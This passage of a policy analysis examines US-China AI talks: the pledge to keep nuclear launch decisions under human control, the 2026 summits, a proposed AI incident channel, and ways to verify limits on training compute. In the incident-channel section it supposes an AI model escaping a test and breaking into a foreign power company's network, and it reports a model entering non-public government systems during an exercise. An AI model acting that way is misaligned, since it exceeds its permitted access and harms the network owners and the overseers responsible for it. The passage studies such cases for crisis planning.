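The statement also provides no way to check compliance. The most obvious breach would be a system that could issue a valid launch order without any human action. Building one could take only a few changes to some of a government's most secret software, and inspectors who examined that software might learn how to disable it. The other side would probably have to rely on spies, or would find out only after a launch.

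A less obvious breach would be harder still to identify. If an officer always approves the computer's recommendation within two seconds, human control is nominal, but the written procedure could be the same as in a country where officers think hard about every warning. Inspectors would have to judge how people behave under pressure, which is much harder than counting chips in a data centre.

Perry World House sees one opportunity for a stronger agreement. Because military AI has commercial origins, some of its standards and testing practices are already public, and governments could refer to these without revealing classified programmes. An agreement on how each country tests AI used in early warning would still rest largely on trust, but it would at least commit both governments to some action.

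The existing promise may hold without inspections because leaders have little reason to break it. Few presidents would want to hand their most important power to a machine. The main exception is a government that fears a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. It might automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter.

China could in principle have more use for automated launch decisions than the United States, because a smaller nuclear force is usually easier to destroy in a first strike. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) cites an estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads in January 2024, against 3,708 in the American arsenal. China may therefore have given up slightly more than the United States, though there is no evidence that it had planned to automate launch decisions.

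### The seven other nuclear-armed states

Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are important to the chip supply but irrelevant to this goal. None of them has nuclear weapons, and no export control could prevent a program that launches a missile when certain sensors are triggered, because it needs so little compute.

The United States and China are enough if the promise is meant only to stop them from automating a nuclear attack on each other. Ensuring that no machine anywhere decides to use nuclear weapons would require all nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea), because any one of them could break the rule alone. An American president has as much reason to fear an automated Russian launch as a Chinese one, and India and Pakistan, which fought for several days in May 2025, could start a nuclear war without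 involving the United States or China.

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have now promised, in some form, to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. The United States, Britain and France did so in a joint document for the 2022 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China followed at the Biden–Xi meeting in Lima.

The United States tried to widen the group in February 2023 by putting similar language into a draft declaration on military AI, which any state could endorse. It removed the clause before publishing the November version. Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that many governments had welcomed the idea, but that the subject needed more discussion and the clause might have deterred some from endorsing the rest. China did not endorse the declaration even without the clause.

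Russia appears to be further from such a commitment. Washington urged Russia in May 2024 to make the same promise as the three Western powers, and in 2025 Russia voted against a UN resolution on the subject. Mexico and other states had proposed the resolution, which covers AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems and demands "human control and oversight". The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* dates the committee vote to 6 November, but NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reported it on 1 November. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

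Six of the nine states that the United Nations lists as opposing the resolution have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three are Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which is not on the list, abstained.

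So three governments that had promised human control voted against a resolution demanding it, and the fourth did not support it. This does not show that they had changed their minds, because they could have objected to other parts of the resolution. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a principle that states relying on those weapons have reason to resist. It also covers far more systems than the Lima statement does. The vote does suggest that nuclear-armed states would rather describe their own restraint than accept a description written by everyone else, which favours small groups over large ones.

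The Non-Proliferation Treaty has not produced an alternative. Its 2026 review conference ended in May without an agreed outcome, even after the chair reduced the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. Even an agreed text would not have covered every nuclear-armed state, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea has announced its withdrawal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February without a successor.

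### A cheap promise and a costly one

The United States gave up almost nothing in the Lima statement, because it had already accepted a stricter version. Lawfare suggests this may have made the proposal less attractive to China, since the Americans were offering nothing new in return. China may also have thought less of the idea because a rival proposed it, a tendency called "reactive devaluation". Sullivan said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times article, that the Chinese naturally regard American proposals to limit a technology as a trap.

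Even a promise that required almost no sacrifice therefore took a year to obtain after the failure at Woodside. A limit on training runs would require both countries to give up something valuable and let each other check compliance, so it would probably take at least as long to agree. But the episode does not show how either government would behave once restraint required a real sacrifice, because neither has had much temptation to cheat.

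The statement also avoided the dispute over export controls that had dominated the Geneva talks. At the Lima meeting, Xi both criticised American export controls and endorsed the statement. He could do both because the statement has nothing to do with chips. A limit on compute would be almost entirely about chips, so China would have good reason to make export controls part of the bargain.

The statement is better evidence for bilateral talks than for bilateral limits. China agreed with the United States alone to something close to what it had turned down in Seoul two months earlier. Perhaps China prefers to deal with the United States as an equal and dislikes signing texts that American allies helped write. But the Seoul text covered much more than nuclear weapons, and China has not said which part it disliked, so the number of parties may not have been why it refused.

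The promise also came from a president with two months left in office. When a reporter asked whether Donald Trump would honour it, Sullivan said he had no assurances. He urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested. The United States and China held no formal talks on AI risk until 2026.

The Trump administration has since moved closer to the idea without clearly reaffirming the statement. According to the Chinese account of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both sides agreed that "AI must be kept under human control", which Lonergan interprets as an echo of the Lima statement. That wording is broader and vaguer, with no reference to nuclear weapons, and the American passages she quotes from the same summit concern a new dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer in November 2026, when he said that humans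 must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but he was giving a spoken summary and did not repeat the nuclear pledge.

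## What the 2026 summits produced, and what can interrupt the talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at all three of their 2026 meetings, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The two governments have put only two results in writing, a dialogue between officials and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The other results are known from what one side told reporters or published on its own.

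### Beijing, May

Xi welcomed Trump to Beijing on 14 May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to an AI dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had published an account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on 17 May. It had still not formally announced the dialogue when the newsletter Geopolitechs covered Guo's statement in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

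American officials confirmed the discussions in television interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails and that he wanted some, but that it was hard to agree on any while the two countries were competing.

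Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, observes that after the summit Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. On AI, however, Beijing announced the practical result.

### Washington, September

Shortly before Xi's state visit of 23–25 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. It was the first under Trump, but Biden's officials had held AI talks with China in Geneva in 2024.

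On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The agreed text is short. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI as item seven. The two sides would establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's version, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is almost the same, judging by the passages quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and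 incident channel* (Stan, 2026), except that it replaces "AI" with "super intelligence". Trump prefers that term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence in MIRI's sense. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese ministry did not use it.

Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Neither that promise nor the statement about human control in another Chinese account is among the ministry's eight items. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

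### Shenzhen, November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China had not publicly listed these subjects. A week later neither government had announced a date for the November exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

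The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI, and Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The account mentions no agreement on AI and no meeting of the dialogue.

The report of agreed "guardrails" comes from Trump, who said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures for AI, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) used a firmer phrase than any in the Chinese account. Nobody has published a list of the measures. Trump had also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects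 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants only Washington and Beijing to write the rules.

The promise about military decisions comes from Bessent, who described it in two ways in a 20 November interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later he said that no "major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved. A drone that chose its own targets during an operation ordered by a general would break the first rule but not the second. The official Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention the promise, and neither government has named an office to carry it out.

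Officials do run the dialogue, though they are not AI specialists. In 2024 the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. In 2026 Bessent and He, who also negotiate tariffs, have handled the preparations. They have direct access to their presidents and regular reasons to meet, which a separate committee of experts might lack. But they can also more easily offer a concession on trade or chips in return for one on AI.

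### How an incident channel would work

Bessent has said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. The governments have published no procedure, but any warning would probably have to go through these steps:

1. A developer discovers that its model has done something dangerous, such as breaking into a foreign computer network.
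2. The developer tells its own government.
3. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, and how much to reveal.
4. They send a message to a known office in the other capital, where someone is on duty and confirms receipt.
5. The receiving government warns whoever is at risk, asks questions, and holds back from retaliating while it checks the story.

Every step after the first has a gap. Bessent said in May that the American companies' cooperation with the government was entirely voluntary, so Washington might not hear of an incident in time. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to disclose. EconoTimes adds that nobody has said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

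Suppose an American model escapes from a test and enters the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers see what looks like an attack from American servers. Washington tells Beijing that it was an accident and that the intrusion will stop within ten minutes. A deliberate attacker could send the same message to buy time, so Beijing needs evidence it can check. If the intrusion stops on schedule, that would be weak evidence of an accident. A full list of the machines the model entered would be stronger evidence, but it would also show Beijing what the model can do, so American officials might refuse to send it.

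In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. He points to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. The two governments set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't agree until 1971 on a list of nuclear incidents that each had to report immediately. The 1971 agreement also required a country whose weapon was involved in an accident to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. A hotline can therefore be useful before its rules exist, though AI can change a great deal in eight years.

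Some dangerous incidents would never reach this channel. According to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* (2026), military sources told CNN that an AI error in the spring nearly led the United States to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East. No model had escaped, and commanders who believed the false information would not have known there was anything to report. A call between the two militaries might have helped. In September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so it was not yet in place.

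Other incidents would involve a third country. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia. Two countries are enough to keep them from misreading each other's accidents, but warning everyone whom an American or Chinese model might harm requires including other countries.

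### What the talks should aim at

Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the talks should aim for mutual limits. Exchanging views leaves both countries free to build what they had already planned. Limits would restrict them, but would also require sacrifices and inspections that the Lima statement did not require. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so much for competition that strong joint action is very difficult.

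Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, favour reducing risks without limiting development. One of them, Kyle Chan, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could delay even these. His suggestion is close to what Bessent expected from Shenzhen, and to Knight and Singer's proposal that the two countries share testing methods but not results. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to.

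The newsletter ChinaTalk has been associated with a more modest format, narrow working groups. A group on AI and biological weapons, for example, could bring together a few specialists without a presidential summit. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the September summit produced no major breakthroughs but valued its working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

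A country could start with working groups and move on to limits later, so these positions are partly about timing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed such a sequence to the UN Security Council in September, starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then adding verification. The main disagreement is about whether talks are worth having if they never lead to limits. They seem to be, because the incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake even if both countries kept racing. The channel would be worth much less if Washington had to give China access to more chips in exchange for it.

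Beijing would like to exchange safety promises for chips, since looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. But chips are harder to take back than promises. If the United States sold China 100,000 advanced chips in return for a promise about testing, and China dropped the promise a year later, Washington could stop further sales, but China would keep the chips it had. It could use them for years, including to train the models that the promise was about.

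Washington could reduce this risk by selling in small batches, each conditional on evidence that China was keeping its word. Renting out computing power in foreign data centres would be safer still, because the owner can cut off the customer. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on such access and on other advanced chips, which made it harder for Washington to use rented computing power in bargaining.

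There is no clear evidence that Trump has traded chips for AI safety. In May Bessent said that he knew nothing about reported approvals of Nvidia H200 chip sales, and that the Commerce Department made such decisions, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In November he said that the H200 was still the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few. If that is right, offering the H200 would gain the United States little, and it would probably have to offer better chips to get a serious promise from Beijing.

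The American lead creates another difficulty. Bessent said in May that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the purpose was to make the American lead permanent. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators predicted before the September summit that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI. Washington did so in November.

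### Taiwan, chips and elections

China has repeatedly broken off security talks with the United States over Taiwan. It suspended military exchanges in October 2008 and again in January 2010 because of American arms sales to the island. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between senior commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on drugs, crime, migration and climate change. The two presidents did not agree to restore the military channels until November 2023.

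That month officials from the two countries also held their first talks on nuclear arms control in years. China suspended the talks in July 2024, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan, and there was no second round.

Beijing cancelled the meetings on safety at sea, even though they dealt with practical questions, such as how to keep ships and aircraft from colliding, and both navies benefited from them. This suggests that narrow working groups may not survive a crisis. A government may even be tempted to close a useful channel, because doing so shows how angry it is without disrupting trade.

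A hotline also fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. A serious AI incident would probably cause a similar quarrel. The channel needs a rule that both sides will keep answering while other contacts are suspended, but they have not announced one.

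Chip controls have disrupted talks less than disputes over Taiwan have. In October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping restrictions on chip exports to China, and Biden and Xi still met in Bali the following month. The measures of 16 November 2026 did not stop the Shenzhen meeting either. Beijing seems to treat chips as something to bargain over and Taiwan as a reason to break off talks, though a few cases cannot prove this. In Shenzhen, Xi warned the American side to "avoid major setbacks" over Taiwan. According to the Chinese account, Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence.

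So even talks between only the United States and China depend on Taiwan. Washington could try to protect the AI dialogue by delaying arms sales to Taiwan, but Taiwan would then wait longer for weapons for the sake of an arrangement in which it has no voice.

American politics could interrupt the talks too. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as threats to the present calm. The trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, and the presidents expect to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But Trump leaves office in January 2029, and his successor could let the talks lapse, as Trump's own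 officials did with Biden's dialogue with China.

### Steadier or slower with more members

Talks between two governments end if one walks out, but in a larger group the others can carry on, and the absent government can return without appearing to give in to its rival. On 1 November 2023, while the military channels were still closed, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety with 26 other countries and the European Union. In the summer of 2024, soon after suspending arms control talks with Washington, China began coordinating the regular nuclear discussions it holds with the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

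These examples suggest that Beijing finds it easier to stay in multilateral talks than in bilateral talks with the United States. But the Bletchley Declaration was only a general statement of concern, and attending a large meeting is no substitute for a crisis hotline that someone answers at any hour. Adding members would also bring more disputes into the talks, since China has its own with Japan and India.

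A larger group would also be slower, and it might lose the United States. Kratsios has said that Washington rejects any "globalist scheme of control", and the Americans have asked the G20 not to govern AI. A government might reluctantly use the incident channel to tell one rival that a model had escaped and how, but it would tell thirty governments much less, because any of them could leak or use the details.

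Two members are therefore better than many for the channel, provided that it can survive when everything else is suspended. One or two trusted outsiders could help keep it open by hosting technical meetings or passing on messages when Washington and Beijing are not speaking, as Knight and Singer suggest Britain might.

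## What the two could verify without help from other states

The United States and China are unlikely to accept a limit on training unless each can check that the other is keeping to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into two tasks: confirming that declared chips are doing only what their owners say, and confirming that nobody has a large stock of undeclared ones. The two governments could do most of the checking of declared chips by themselves, but a search for undeclared chips would soon involve other countries.

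### What the units mean

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses two kinds of unit. FLOP measures the total arithmetic in a training run, however long the run takes. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed equal to that of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Dividing the total by the speed gives the length of the run.

Scher and colleagues assume that developers would use less precise 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed, and get half the theoretical maximum out of each chip. An H100 then does about 10^15 useful operations a second, and 16 of them do 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, 16 unmonitored chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft's monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10^24, where its ban starts. This arithmetic is the basis for the draft's rule that groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents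 must stay in monitored facilities.

Bigger clusters reach it much faster:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Draft's target for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable starts with the largest clusters because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. It is less certain for the small ones. The text of the agreement gives members 120 days to locate every group of more than 16, but the search for the smallest is expected to take about two years, according to the appendix.

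### Declaring the chips

Each government would submit a register listing the location, type, number and network connections of the chips in every covered group, with serial numbers where possible. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before any chips moved. Owners of small clusters would have to move them into monitored facilities, but could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

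Washington and Beijing can each do this at home by requiring companies to report, obtaining sales records, questioning the technicians who build data centres and sending the police to anyone who seems to be hiding something. Smuggled chips would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025, and the owners have a reason not to report them. Beijing could buy the chips or promise not to punish anyone who declared them, and Washington would probably have to tolerate either.

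The two countries could verify only some of the chips in data centres abroad. The US government could order an American company to report the chips it owns in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company's chips would appear in neither country's register.

### Comparing the declarations with other evidence

Each side would check the other's register against evidence that the other does not control. Satellites are the obvious source, and neither side needs the other's permission to use them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance reliably finds data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A site of that size could complete a banned run in little more than a day, according to the table above, so satellites alone can't be used to enforce a limit as low as 10^24.

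Production records can help reveal chips missing from a country's register. Suppose they show that buyers in one country received 1,000,000 chips. The country's register lists 960,000, and certificates show that owners destroyed another 20,000. The remaining 20,000 might be a clerical error, but together they could complete a banned run in 14 hours, so their number matters even though they are only 2% of the total.

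Nvidia, an American company, designs and sells most of the world's AI chips, so much of the paperwork is already in the United States. But if China used Nvidia's records to check the United States, it would be relying on the country it was checking. Taiwan's TSMC could independently report how many chips it had made. SK Hynix and Samsung, the two South Korean firms that, with America's Micron, make the high-speed memory these chips need, could do the same for their memory. China would hold the records for chips made in China, so the United States would want its own inspectors in the factories there.

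Third countries also hold the records of resold chips. If a trader abroad buys 5,000 chips and resells them, the manufacturer's books show only the first sale, but the trader's government can look up the resale.

Epoch AI's public research gives a rough idea of how much records can reveal. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but that its survey of large data centres identified the sites of only 15%. Intelligence agencies should do better, but even for them, finding out who bought a chip is much easier than finding out where it is.

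### Sending inspectors

Inspectors would visit the declared sites, count a sample of the chips, check serial numbers and install cameras to show whether anyone removed or replaced the chips. The two governments could do this routine work on each other's territory without anyone else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

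Chinese inspectors could visit an American company's data centre in a third country only if the host country let them in, but the host would not have to join the agreement. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent. Its two parties were the United States and the Soviet Union, but American missile bases were in five Western European countries and some Soviet ones were in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The host countries accepted inspections under separate agreements.

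Video could reduce the need for visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a report from the think tank IAPS on tracking American chips abroad, describes walkthroughs in which a remote auditor directs someone carrying a camera around the building, and rates the method as relatively established. A host might accept video more readily than a team of foreign officials, though Beijing might find it less convincing than a visit.

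Undeclared sites are harder to verify because the draft lets each country block inspections of its own sites. A member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious building. If both members of the Executive Council, the United States and China, agree, the inspected country must open the building within 24 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, gives the inspected country no right of refusal, and its council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member of the convention has ever requested a challenge inspection.

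Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate could count as evidence of a violation, but a government may also refuse because a building contains military secrets. Neutral inspectors could look inside and report only whether it held AI chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests another option, international search warrants approved by a judge whose appointment the host country had accepted. The two countries could manage without outsiders at declared sites, where both have already agreed to inspections, but outsiders would be very useful at disputed sites.

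### Confirming what the chips are doing

From outside, a data centre that serves customers with an existing model can look much like one that is training a new model, so the draft relies mainly on on-site inspectors to verify declared training. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must hand over its training code and an estimate of the total computation, and let inspectors examine its data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and they may not take any data away.

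Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour restricting the connections between chips that are supposed to be serving customers. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The restriction might interfere with permitted services that handle images or video, and it might not prevent training if new techniques need less communication.

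Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work and check whether the results match. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the developer's secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that combines such a "mutually verified" data centre with special-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary ones. The two governments could jointly build and guard the shared data centre in either country. Finding chips for it might be harder, because either Beijing would have to trust American designs or Washington would have to trust Chinese ones.

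If none of this gives enough confidence, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. This is expensive but simple, and the two countries can do it without help from other states.

### Responding when something looks wrong

Under the draft, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can then order more monitoring, require a country to give up chips or call for sanctions. The council again needs consensus, so if it has only two members, the accused can block any of these measures. The complaining country could then act only on its own, such as by resuming its training, imposing its own sanctions or threatening force.

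The deadlines are also too long for large sites. A site with 100,000 chips could finish a banned run before anyone had acknowledged the complaint, so safety there depends on inspectors and equipment already in place when the run begins. Complaints and challenge inspections are better suited to hidden clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, which need at least 12 days to finish a banned run.

### What is ready now

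Surveys published since 2024 largely agree that verification methods relying on people are ready, while those relying on secure hardware are not. Scher and Thiergart estimated that countries could set up chip registers and physical inspections in less than a year, but that chips able to securely report their own location were at least two years away. A faster option would be to seal an existing chip in a tamper-proof box with a small monitoring computer, which they estimated would take one to two years to develop and another year to make and fit.

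That was in November 2024. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips and still thought the best estimate was two to five more years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a judgement that the highest level of assurance, which combines surprise inspections with hardware checks and monitoring for active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

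Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about the eventual result. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, any one of which could in principle detect violations by itself:

- Security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. All three still have unsolved technical problems, and a determined state could probably defeat today's versions.
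- Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. These need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, since whistleblowing and interviews depend on the loyalty of the people involved.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. This would suit two rivals well, but it covers only known clusters, and Cankaya states that preventing undeclared ones is outside its scope.

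The United States and China could develop these tools together before they agree on any limit. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification one of the more suitable subjects for joint research. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force until 1990, after they had settled how to measure the explosions. Some Chinese and Western researchers have already started on the AI equivalent. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate.

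### When only one side needs checking

Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which China does nearly all the checking. An American company, working with the US government, develops an AI system that can do nearly all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will quickly design far more capable successors, and threatens war. To avoid war, the United States agrees to slow down and lets China verify that it has. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States because China has so little compute. In return for peace, China might also get access to older American models or a share of the economic gains.

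This arrangement would need no other states if three conditions held. The relevant American chips would have to be in the United States, or the US government would have to move them there or switch them off. China would have to be confident that no American ally was continuing the work. And the goal would have to be slowing the leader down, because the owners of the remaining 20% of the chips could still use them as they liked.

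The last condition rules out the draft's ban. If the world has 20.2 million AI chips, 20% of them is about 4 million, and 1,000 chips could exceed the 10^24 limit in 12 days. The scenario's 80% is also slightly high, since the latest estimate of the American share is 72%. China would want to see American-owned data centres in other countries too.

### Which promises the pair could check alone

The two governments could verify promises about declared sites in their own countries. They could confirm that a developer had run an agreed safety test, that a known data centre was being used only to serve customers, or that a company had announced a large training run in advance. Inspectors and cameras are enough for most of these checks.

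They could probably also verify a limit on training if it were high enough. A run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the draft's ban threshold, would take 100,000 H100s about four months, and a site just large enough for satellites to detect reliably would need more than three years. Such a limit would permit far more capable models than Scher and colleagues want. It would also become harder to check over time, because computing power per watt has been rising about 60% a year, and a 10-megawatt site could hold roughly ten times as much computing power in five years. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites.

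A cap on each country's total compute would require cooperation from other states. Taiwan and South Korea would have to share production records, and countries with American or Chinese data centres would have to admit inspectors. Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree to host Plan A's data centres. None of these states would need a seat on the council or full membership. Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for chips. Whether Washington could use legal pressure to make the factories cooperate is a separate question.

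A worldwide ban at 10^24 would require more from other states. Any country with 1,000 chips could break it, so all such countries would have to accept the limit, declare their chips and open their sites to inspection, which would make them parties in practice even if the agreement didn't call them that.

Some commitments would remain hard to verify even if every country joined, including the draft's restrictions on AI research. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, mainly because most researchers and companies obey the law. The two governments would rely more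 on deterrence than on inspection for this part of the agreement.

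## Whether the two can control the chip supply without allied states as members

Production records from Taiwan and South Korea would help Washington and Beijing find undeclared chips. Factories there also make most of the world's new AI chips and the memory used with them, so a limit on compute would not last long if the manufacturers ignored it. Neither Washington nor Beijing governs those factories, although Beijing claims Taiwan.

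### From design to data centre

American companies such as Nvidia design most leading AI chips, using American software. TSMC then prints the designs onto silicon wafers in Taiwan. It needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for the finest layers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the latest generation of these machines, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS.

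Before each exposure, a machine from Japan's Tokyo Electron coats the disc with light-sensitive chemicals, the best of which are also Japanese. American and Japanese machines etch the pattern, add material and check for faults, layer after layer, for months. TSMC mounts the finished processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea. The package sits on a base insulated with a film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company. Other firms, many of them Taiwanese, build the chips into servers and ship them to data centres.

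Industry estimates for 2025 give a rough idea of how few suppliers there are:

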